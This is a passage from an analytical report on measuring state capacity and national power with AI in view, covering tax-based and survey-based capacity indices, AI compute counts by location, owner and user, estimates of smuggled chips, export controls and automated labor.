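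Hanson and Sigman divide state capacity into extracting revenue, coercing people and administering services and rules. Other scholars have used at least seven divisions, but Hanson and Sigman wanted the fewest that a modern state needs. They expect the three to grow together, because collecting taxes requires records and ultimately police, who need wages. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) turns this idea into a formal model and adds credible law as a fourth element. In the model, improving one element is worth more when the others are strong, so courts, for example, achieve little where nobody enforces their rulings.

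### What tax revenue shows

A common proxy for state capacity is tax revenue as a share of GDP. In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama gives two reasons for using it: collecting taxes takes capacity, and the money then pays for capacity elsewhere. *The Great Revenue Divergence* reports that central governments in Western Europe and its offshoots took in 43 percent of GDP on average between 2010 and 2019, compared with 27 percent in non-European countries.

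However, governments do not always tax as much as they could. Fukuyama points out that the United States raised much more in the two world wars than it does in peacetime, so its usual tax ratio reflects a preference about the size of government as well as an ability to collect taxes. Officials can also waste or steal what they collect, and a government funded by oil may have little need for tax collectors.

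The type of tax a government collects also provides some evidence of its capacity. A government can collect trade taxes by watching only ports and border posts, while an income tax requires records on millions of people. Hanson and Sigman therefore treat a high share of revenue from income taxes as a sign of capacity and a high share from trade taxes as a sign of weakness.

Another approach is to compare the tax a government collects with what it could collect. Langford and Ohlenburg (2016) estimated an upper limit on tax revenue for 85 economies without large natural resources, based mainly on their industries, education and trade. In 2009, actual collection ranged from 38 percent of the limit in Guatemala to 90 percent in Sweden. The comparison accounts for some economies being harder to tax than others, but Guatemala's figure could still be low either because officials were unable to collect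 more or because politicians did not want them to.

### Adjusting power scores for political capacity

Decades earlier, Organski and Kugler (1977), in *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars*, had used a similar comparison to improve measures of national power. They started from the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, which Israel won in six days. Before the war, Egypt had 61 percent of the two countries' combined power when measured by gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, and 73 percent by the method behind the CINC.

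Organski and Kugler blamed the lack of any measure of how well a political system extracts resources from its society. Their remedy was an index of tax effort, which later grew into a measure called relative political capacity. *Appendix One* of their book *The War Ledger* defines it as

Tax effort = actual tax ratio / predicted tax ratio

The predicted ratio comes from a regression that estimates what countries with similar economic resources usually collect. A score above 1 means that a government collects more than predicted.

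To adjust a power score, the analyst multiplies a country's output by its tax effort. Suppose country A has a GDP of $400 billion and collects 15 percent of it in taxes, while the regression predicts 20 percent. Its tax effort is 15/20, or 0.75. Country B has a GDP of $240 billion and collects 30 percent, while the regression predicts 24 percent, so its tax effort is 1.25. After the adjustment, both countries score $300 billion. For Israel to overtake Egypt after this adjustment, its tax effort had to be more than 1.56 times Egypt's if the analyst started from GNP, or more than 2.7 times if the analyst used the CINC's method. Organski and Kugler also took account of foreign military aid, which mattered a great deal in the Middle East and Vietnam.

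Organski and Kugler tested their measure, which corrects a nation's output for its political system's ability to mobilize resources, on the Arab-Israeli wars, the Vietnam War, the Korean War and the brief war between China and India in the Himalayas. *The War Ledger* concludes that predicting the winner requires knowing both a nation's resources and its political system's ability to mobilize them. But Organski and Kugler deliberately chose wars that older measures would have gotten wrong, so their test can show that the correction helps where output misleads, but not how often it would make a correct prediction wrong.

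Their choice of wars partly answers the objection that tax ratios reflect a government's willingness to tax as well as its ability. They picked conflicts in which the main combatants tried wholeheartedly to win, and so had good reason to tax as heavily as they could. The objection remains strong in peacetime. Hanson and Sigman consider relative political capacity a different concept from state capacity, and found only a weak correlation between the two.

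*Relative political capacity* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) presents the latest version of the data, which covers 168 countries from 1960 to 2018. TransResearch Consortium's *Political performance measures* adds two other measures to the tax measure. One estimates how well a government mobilizes its population, and the other compares its spending with the pattern that would maximize economic growth. The spending measure again fails to distinguish ability from willingness, because a government that skillfully built up its army at the expense of growth would score badly.

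The tax adjustment has one property that would be valuable for tracking AI. If T is tax revenue and p is the predicted tax ratio, the adjusted score is

GDP × (T / GDP) / p = T / p

GDP cancels out of the adjusted score, so the score rises only if the government collects more tax or its economy becomes harder to tax. Suppose AI raised a country's GDP by half but its tax revenue by only a fifth, because most of the profits went to companies abroad. If the population stayed the same, Beckley's measure of net resources would more than double. If the predicted ratio of tax to GDP also stayed the same, the adjusted score would rise by a fifth, which seems a much better estimate of what the government had gained.

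### Asking people who deal with the state

Tax records show little about whether a court is honest or a clinic is open, so other measures rely on people's judgment. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are among the most widely used. They combine 14 surveys of households and firms with 21 sources based on expert assessments, and cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024 (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Of the six indicators, Government Effectiveness comes closest to measuring state capacity, since it covers public services, the civil service, and how well a government makes and carries out policy.

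The World Bank treats each source as a noisy measure of the same underlying quality of governance, gives more weight to sources with smaller errors, and publishes a margin of error. On a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5, one source whose errors vary as much as governance itself would give a 90 percent margin of 1.16 points either way, and nine such sources would give a margin of 0.52. But this calculation assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If nine analysts had read the same reports and shared the same misconceptions, their ratings would provide little more information than one analyst's, but the published margin would still be 0.52.

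Shared misconceptions are likely when a country has a strong reputation. Hanson and Sigman warn that analysts who rate a bureaucracy may instead be judging the economy or social conditions. Fukuyama adds that experts can mean different things when they answer the same question, and that a good score can have an unexpected cause. He suspects that North Korea has little street crime and few attempted coups, so a high score for the absence of violence would not show that a country has the kind of effective police most people want.

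Jiang and colleagues reply that perceptions matter because firms and citizens act on them, and that corruption leaves too few records for official statistics to measure it. Governments also find it harder to manipulate outside surveys than their own figures. The World Bank excludes ratings compiled from other ratings, and leaving out any one of the 35 sources hardly changes the scores. These are good reasons to keep using such ratings, but leaving out one source at a time would not detect a mistake that most of the sources share.

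The indicators are also slow to show change. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7 percent of economies improved by more than the margins of error, and about 6 percent declined by more than those margins. When a source publishes no new data in a given year, the World Bank reuses the old figures, and one of the surveys appears only every three to five years. Even if AI transformed a government within a year, the government's score could take several years to reflect the change fully.

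### One estimate from 21 indicators

Hanson and Sigman combine expert ratings with tax records, census dates and counts of soldiers and police. They treat state capacity as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that influences several things people can observe. For a given country and year, their main model is

xₖ = cₖ + λₖy + εₖ

where xₖ is the country's figure on indicator k, y is its capacity, and εₖ is an error. The constant cₖ sets the indicator's starting level, and λₖ is the link between the two, meaning how much the indicator changes when capacity rises by one point. The model is estimated from all countries and years together, by searching for the capacities and links that best reproduce the data. When one indicator is missing, the others still provide an estimate.

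The data cover up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015, with a median of 12 of the 21 indicators available. Hanson and Sigman tried models with one, two and three hidden quantities, and only the one-quantity model consistently reached a stable answer. They take this as evidence that extraction, coercion and administration reinforce one another in practice. The result may also mean that the available indicators are too crude to separate them.

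| Indicator | Correlation with estimated capacity |
|---|---|
| Quality of the statistical system | 0.83 |
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 0.81 |
| Law and order | 0.77 |
| Military spending per person | 0.70 |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Military personnel per 1,000 people | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | 0.03 |
| Trade taxes as a share of tax revenue | −0.67 |

The number of police officers has almost no relation to capacity. One plausible reason is that weak governments, or those at war, hire more soldiers and police. Another is that training, organization and equipment matter more than numbers. Either way, the CINC's count of military personnel is a poor measure of a government's ability to keep order.

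Estimated capacity correlates closely with wealth (0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per person). Hanson and Sigman make a convincing case that it measures more than wealth, using an experiment by other researchers, who had sent ten letters with undeliverable addresses to each of 159 countries and waited for the post office to return them. About 60 percent came back, after 228 days on average. Among equally rich countries, those that scored one point higher on capacity returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and did so 69 days sooner. One point is roughly the standard deviation of the scores, so these differences are large.

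A national score also hides differences within a country. Hanson and Sigman summarize the work of the political scientist Hillel Soifer, who includes a state's reach across its territory among the main aspects of infrastructural power. Fukuyama wants separate figures for each major agency. Brazil is known for "islands of excellence" within an uneven state. Researchers have rated more than 300 of its federal agencies, but they had no similar figures for its states and cities.

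Hanson and Sigman regard local studies as a complement to their own, which is reasonable because nobody has such detailed data for 160 countries. As a compromise, Fukuyama suggests rating a few functions that every government performs, such as keeping order, running schools and registering the population. This approach would be particularly suitable for measuring the effects of AI, since software may improve a tax office long before it improves a village school.

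### When software does the officials' work

Hanson and Sigman's model holds each link λₖ constant over time. This simplification is sensible as long as governments everywhere need trained people to do most of their work. If software takes over that work, the links can change, and the same figures will then no longer indicate the same capacity.

Suppose an index estimates a government's capacity, y, from two equally weighted indicators. In past data, the number of trained tax officers per 10,000 people was 2 + 4y, and tax revenue as a percentage of GDP was 20 + 5y. A country with 10 officers per 10,000 people and revenue of 30 percent of GDP therefore had a capacity of 2 by either indicator. It then installs software that checks tax returns, cuts its staff to 4 officers per 10,000 people, and collects the same revenue as before.

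| | Officers per 10,000 people | Capacity from officers | Revenue (% of GDP) | Capacity from revenue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 2.0 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After the software | 4 | 0.5 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The index shows a steep decline although the government can still do everything it could before. The government now ranks below a neighbor that lacks the software and has 8 officers, revenue of 27.5 percent and a capacity of 1.5. Adding indicators reduces the error but may not remove it. With 12 equally weighted indicators, the score would fall by 0.125 if only one drifted in this way, and by 0.5 if four did.

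Drift can also make a government look more capable than it is. In Hanson and Sigman's data, the indicator most closely related to capacity is the quality of the statistical system. A ministry could use AI to fill gaps in its figures and publish a better yearbook without being able to collect any more tax. If the statistics score used to equal 50 + 15y, where y is capacity, a rise from 50 to 80 would look like a two-point gain in capacity.

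This problem has not yet affected the published estimates on a large scale. The series still ended in 2015 when the University of Gothenburg's Quality of Government Institute downloaded it in November 2025, according to the institute's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*. Anyone who extends it to the present will have to decide whether the old links still hold.

An obvious remedy is to re-estimate the links every year, but then if the number of tax officers halved everywhere, the figures alone could not show whether capacity had fallen or the link between staffing and capacity had changed. Until its 2025 revision, the World Bank settled this by fixing the world average of governance at zero and re-estimating the links every year, so its scores could not show a worldwide improvement. Since then, it has kept the links fixed and let the average move. Neither approach would work well if governments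 adopted AI at different speeds, because the links would then differ between countries in the same year.

A better check would be to give every government the same task each year and record what happens, as the researchers did with the letters. They could also file a small legal claim in each country, or test whether a random sample of households receives a benefit it is entitled to. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) criticizes cybersecurity and AI capacity frameworks for assessing institutions without measuring whether their capacity reaches households. A few tasks with fixed rules would show whether it does, and help to show which old indicators had drifted.

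Fukuyama rejects measures based on results, partly because results depend on society as well as government. Pupils' test scores, for instance, depend heavily on family and friends. Other scholars disagree, and the World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes the field as split between the two views. Fukuyama's objection applies strongly to measures of education and health but much less to the return of a letter, which depends on little except the postal service.

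### Capacity that a government rents

There is little evidence so far that buying AI makes a weak government capable. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in the Global South, found that institutions were a harder constraint than technology. A model that predicts landslides helps only if officials can warn a village and rescue the people there. The drift in the example is therefore most likely to appear first in states that already have good records and working agencies.

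*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives a reason to publish a separate score for each part of state capacity. In its comparison across countries, human capital was associated with growth in the AI sector, but digital administration was not associated with smaller AI failures. The second result covers only failures that had become public, and the paper treats both results as a check on whether its theory is plausible. Still, if AI strengthens one part of a state and leaves another unchanged, a single score will hide the difference.

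State capacity scores also include abilities that companies supply to governments. Hanson and Sigman define capabilities as resources and skills internal to the state. But *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that states increasingly have to choose which foreign power's data and computing infrastructure to depend on, and that technology companies now do work that governments once did. Several critics of Fukuyama had already objected that he ignored governance by private actors, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013). If a tax office ran on a company's AI model, its revenue would count fully toward state capacity even if the company could switch the model off. An analyst could correct for this by estimating how much the office would still collect a month after losing its supplier.

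The number of officials is worth recording even where it no longer indicates capacity, because it affects how many people are in a position to refuse an order. In the invented country, a leader who wanted to use the tax office to ruin political opponents once needed the cooperation of 10 officers per 10,000 people and now needs only 4, although the government is no more capable than before.

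## Counting compute by location, owner and user

Compute is the most obvious resource to add to an index of power, but an analyst can count it by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. For example, a tax office that runs on a rented AI model may depend on chips that another company owns, in a data center in another country. The American lead over China ranges from about 5 to 1 to about 13 to 1, depending on how the analyst counts.

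### Why chips are worth counting

Training a model takes compute, and so does every use of it. Ideas and software can spread at almost no cost, and a stolen model can run in a hundred places at once, but a chip running one company's work is unavailable to everyone else. Shares of a total therefore mean more for compute than for scientific papers or lines of code.

Compute is also scarce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. Demand still exceeded supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026.

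Counting compute is feasible because only a few companies design the leading chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI estimates the number of each chip model sold, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and media reports. Epoch AI then multiplies each number by the chip's rated performance and expresses the result in H100-equivalents. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million.

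Epoch AI then divides the total among owners using financial filings, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers, which relies partly on satellite images and permits. To divide the total by location, it uses customs records and adds the chips that China makes for itself. Customs records are useful because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026).

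Estimates of use start mainly from electricity, and OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 offers a check on them. If OpenAI's fleet averaged 1 million H100-equivalents over the year, it ran for 8.76 billion chip-hours, which implies a price of

$16 billion / 8.76 billion = $1.83 per hour

That is a believable rental price, so the two methods roughly agree. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), by contrast, bases its ownership figures directly on the sales estimates, so an error in the number of chips sold would carry over to every owner's total.

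### One data center, several answers

Epoch AI's 2025 list of AI clusters includes a large site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle was expected to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The site's compute counts toward the United States' total by location, Oracle's by owner, and OpenAI's by user. None of it counts toward Microsoft's total, although Microsoft's contract would give it some control over the chips.

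Counting by location, owner or user gives the same national totals for Abilene, because all the companies there are American. The totals would differ for a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with several American companies. Worldwide, the choice of count greatly changes the apparent balance between the United States and China.

| Count | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
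|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| AI compute, by country where it ended up | From 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| AI compute, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% | 13 to 1 |

The 75 and 15 percent that Segal quotes come from the cluster data, which cover only sites that somebody has identified. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Missing sites change the ratio of American to Chinese capacity only if the list misses a larger share of one country's capacity than of the other's. If it contained 60 percent of American capacity and 40 percent of China's, the true ratio would be 3.3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The list also includes plans and rumors. One entry, a Meta campus that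 Epoch AI marks as unlikely, is listed at 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as all the AI chips sold through 2025.

The customs-based estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives the 72 and 10 percent. The American share is rising, and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported. China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 percent of the compute. Its average chip therefore had about half the rated performance of the average chip elsewhere:

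(10 / 18) / (90 / 82) = 0.51

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google as the largest owner of AI compute, with about 5 million H100-equivalents. That is a quarter of the world total and more than four times as much as all Chinese companies together. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The ratio of these five companies' compute to that of all Chinese companies is 13 to 1. The ratio for all American companies is somewhat higher, because the five don't include other American owners such as SpaceX and CoreWeave. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category, so its figures can't show whether compute is concentrating within China.

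No comparable count by user exists for China. The five leading American developers, whose shares gave a CON of 0.17, used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 31 percent of all chips sold, but some of those chips had not yet been installed. If chips take one quarter to start running, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If chips take two quarters, 12 million were in operation and the five used 51 percent.

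Who counts as the user is also debatable. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue without controlling the machines. Counting those servers as OpenAI's would raise its compute by about a quarter. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from the company now called SpaceXAI. A count by user moves all of that compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, while the counts by owner and location stay the same.

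OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling every year while the world's tripled. If both companies kept up that pace from a combined 20 percent, they would have about 80 percent after five years. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration. It seems unlikely to happen in full, because the two companies would reach the limits of world chip production well before then, but it shows that compute can concentrate among users even if no country's share changes.

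Which count to use depends on whose power is being measured. Location matters most for a state's power over companies, because a government can tax, regulate or seize chips on its territory. Ownership matters for a company's ability to choose its customers and set the terms it offers them, and use matters for who can train the best models. Adding the three counts together in an index would count the same chip three times.

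### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The ownership figure for China excludes chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide because the estimate rests on two uncertain methods.

One method starts with indictments and press investigations that allege about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but explicitly claim that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could later account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

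Epoch AI discounts allegations of chip smuggling for errors, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks becomes public. If 200,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discount, the estimated total is 250,000 at a share of 80 percent and 2 million at a share of 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both shares possible.

The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the method based on the allegations.

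The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents falls well within Epoch AI's range. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used parts of the same estimate in its model of the black market.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of chip smuggling to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips by late 2026. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of compute to power, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

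Mismatched trade figures are common and often have harmless explanations. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in China's records of trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's records of trade with China. The customs category that covers AI servers also includes ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues reply that the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. These prices are good evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips, but they don't show exactly how many.

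Smuggling changes the ownership count a lot. Chinese companies legally held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Smuggled chips | China's total | Share of world compute | Ratio of the five US companies to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 5.5% | 13 to 1 |
| 290,000 | 1.4 million | 7% | 10 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.8 million | 9% | 8 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 14% | 5 to 1 |

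Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and neither the location count nor the ownership count includes these chips as Chinese. American rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms anywhere in the world. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote rental, combined with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. If the American total is the same in both cases, smuggling, remote rental and H200 sales would together supply half of the compute available to Chinese firms without these measures.

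The new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to offer "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points on a US government scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is

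12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This is less than a tenth of 1 percent of what OpenAI uses. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. But Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A count by location would treat that compute as American.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

These figures all depend on converting chips to H100-equivalents, based on each chip's highest rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 H100s and its newer B200 as about 2.5.

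A chip's speed in use differs from its rated speed. By rated performance, Huawei passed Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI compute in China, but Epoch AI warns that real performance may differ. Suppose American companies got 40 percent of the rated speed out of their chips and Chinese companies, with less mature software, got 30 percent. A rated American lead of 7 to 1 would then be an actual lead of 9.3 to 1.

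The H100-equivalent also ignores memory and the links between chips, which can limit a model's speed as much as arithmetic does. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, has a low rated speed but fast memory, which makes it well suited to running models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, whereas the manufacturer's price for an actual H100 was about $25,000 in two smuggling cases. Part of the difference must come from the lack of legal alternatives, but companies would hardly have paid three times as much if the H100-equivalent measured everything they wanted from a chip.

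In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of capacity to run models that accounts for memory and connections. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. The choice between the index and rated compute depends on whether the analyst cares more about training models or running them.

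Finally, the totals are cumulative, so a chip sold in 2022 still counts even if its owner has since scrapped it. The resulting error is small while the stock is growing fast. If the stock triples every year, chips more than two years old make up only a ninth of it. The error would become serious if sales leveled off, and it may already be larger for countries that have had trouble buying new chips.

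### A large gap in compute, a smaller one in models

If compute determined the quality of AI models, China's best models should be far behind. At OpenAI's rate of growth, a fourfold increase every year, a company with a seventh of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 17 months earlier:

ln 7 / ln 4 = 1.4 years

Estimates of the gap in model quality are smaller. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind American ones. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in models and about seven to one in compute. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so comparisons of public models may understate the lead.

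One possible explanation is that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently. Chan described their shortage of compute, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese companies and officials emphasize efficient models and adoption more than Americans do. But *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that companies constantly copy one another's algorithms. An American laboratory that adopts a Chinese efficiency gain can apply it to seven times as much compute, so efficiency alone should not close the gap unless American laboratories neglect it.

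Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is different because it favors the follower. The follower can copy some of the leader's results for much less than the leader spent discovering them. It could therefore stay close behind with much less compute, although it would struggle to overtake the model it copies.

The national ratio could also be the wrong comparison. The AI Futures Project holds that the compute in a single project is what matters, so a country with 10 percent of the world's compute in one laboratory could beat a country that spreads 72 percent over ten. China does not seem to have concentrated its compute in this way. The group estimates that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute while DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1 percent, so the gap between the two companies was about as large as the gap between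 the countries.

A simpler explanation is that Chinese developers have more compute than the ownership count shows, because they also use smuggled chips and rented compute. Some also trained their models on legally bought American chips. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that DeepSeek did so because restrictions came late. But even if smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the ratio would be 5 to 1, which still corresponds to a lag of about 14 months, so more compute can be only part of the explanation.

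RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests another part of the explanation. Export controls affect a whole AI industry more than they affect any one training run, because even a country short of chips can gather enough for one important model. The shortage appears later, when millions of people want to use the model. Revenue fits this account. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, which is much closer to the gap in compute than to the gap in quality. Lower prices and weaker demand for software in China could also explain the low revenue, so the evidence is only suggestive.

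If RAND is right, compute is a poor proxy for the quality of a country's best model and a better proxy for how much work its AI systems can do. With equally good models and equally efficient chips, a country with seven times the compute can run seven times as many copies. The November rule may help test the rental explanation. If Chinese models fall further behind once developers lose access to rented chips, rental was probably important. If developers lose access and the gap does not widen, distillation and efficiency become more likely explanations.

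### Chokepoints

A stock of chips is also a poor guide to power if someone else controls the supply of new ones. Suppose a country has 10 percent of the world's compute, makes no chips and loses all access to imports, while every other country's stock triples each year. After one year, its share is

10 / (10 + 3 × 90) = 3.6 percent

and after two years it is 1.2 percent, although the country still has every chip it started with. The government or company that can impose such a cutoff has power that no count of its own chips would show.

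China makes chips, but far too few to replace imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of American production that year equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei production equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000. The ratio is between 43:1 and 111:1, far larger than any ratio for the stock. Rhodium Group's projected ratios for 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1, depending mainly on export policy and how fast Chinese production grows.

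Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are less confident that the controls will hold. They argue that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, can produce millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Both forecasts could be right, because a die is not a finished AI chip. It also needs advanced memory and packaging, and the scarcest input sets the limit. If every chip takes two dies and eight stacks of memory, then

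Chips = the smaller of (dies / 2) and (memory stacks / 8)

A country with 2 million dies and 1.6 million memory stacks can make 200,000 chips. Memory limits its output, so doubling the stacks would double the number of chips, but doubling the dies would add none. An index that averaged the country's shares of dies and memory would rise equally in both cases if the two shares started out equal. Memory also seems to be the tighter limit for Huawei, which Epoch AI thinks could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's output by 2028 without foreign supplies. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that chip counts alone do not show which part of the supply chain limits production.

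An index also has to assign production to a country, but a company's headquarters and factories are often in different ones. Feith's figures for the United States include chips that American companies design, most of which pass through Taiwan. Control over design helps Washington decide who may buy these chips, but control over territory matters in a war or an earthquake, which could stop work at a factory in Taiwan whatever the nationality of its customers. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, but neither country could easily do without Taiwan.

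American licensing rules also classify chip buyers by where they are headquartered. Under guidance from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS 2026), a company with a Chinese parent needs a license for advanced chips even outside China. The November rule extends license requirements to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts many transactions with companies headquartered in the United States. Two identical data centers in Malaysia can therefore have very different chances of getting more chips, depending on who owns them.

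An analyst could measure this kind of control with a version of Dahl's subtraction. Control is the compute an actor could get if the supplier cooperated, minus what the actor could get if the supplier refused and there was time to find substitutes. In Rhodium Group's projection for 2027, strict enforcement would remove half of the compute available to Chinese firms. The result depends heavily on the time allowed, since a refusal that does serious harm in the first year may lead the actor to build its own factories by the tenth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who want looser controls make this argument, and Rhodium Group's scenarios support it in part. Under strict enforcement, the ratio in 2030 is 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly but only 5 to 1 if it grows fast.

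China has chokepoints of its own. It supplies just over 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, but has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chip production requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. An index based on shares of total supplies would include the 5 percent but would not show the dependence. In January 2026, when China was far behind by every count of compute, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain advanced chips to China. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a British briefing, attributes the softer American position partly to Chinese restrictions on mineral exports.

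## Measuring automated labor

If a country's software starts doing the work of a million clerks, its labor supply grows but its population does not, so the CINC would miss the change. Total and urban population make up a third of the CINC score because a large population can fill both factories and armies. If AI systems and robots can do some of that work, an index of capability needs to count automated labor too. Analysts have tried to measure it by adjusting the population for a country's readiness to use AI, testing how much paid work AI can finish, and converting the hours that AI systems run into hours of human work.

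### Adjusting the population

Economists who wanted to know how much a population could produce first counted heads, then allowed for age, and later for health and schooling. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, objects that all these counts treat ability as separate from the tools people work with. Shin's alternative is the Effective Cognitive Population (ECP):

ECP = N × H × (1 + A × C)

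N is the population. H is the productivity that a child born today can expect to reach, as a fraction of full potential. It comes from a World Bank index of health, education and employment. A measures opportunity to use AI, as the average of a country's scores for digital infrastructure and innovation, and C is its score for regulation and ethics. Both run from 0 to 1 and come from the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. A country with 50 million people, an H of 0.5, an A of 0.6 and a C of 0.7 has an ECP of

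50 million × 0.5 × (1 + 0.42) = 35.5 million

Without the AI term, it would have 25 million. The formula multiplies A by C, so excellent infrastructure adds nothing if the regulation score is zero.

Shin tested the measure on 144 countries by checking how closely it tracks total GDP in 2024. The last column of the table shows the typical error in predicting the GDP of a country left out of the calculation.

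| Measure | Variation in GDP explained (log scale) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 62% | factor of 3.1 |
| Population × H | 85% | factor of 2.1 |
| ECP | 88% | factor of 1.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from health and education. Eighty-nine countries move at least ten places from their rank by population, but 76 of them do so before the AI term is added. Adding it moves the median country by only two more places. Shin found no evidence that infrastructure and regulation reinforce each other, but still multiplies them as a rule for planners. The AI term rises with income, from an average of 0.10 in poor countries to 0.45 in rich ones, so it may partly measure wealth.

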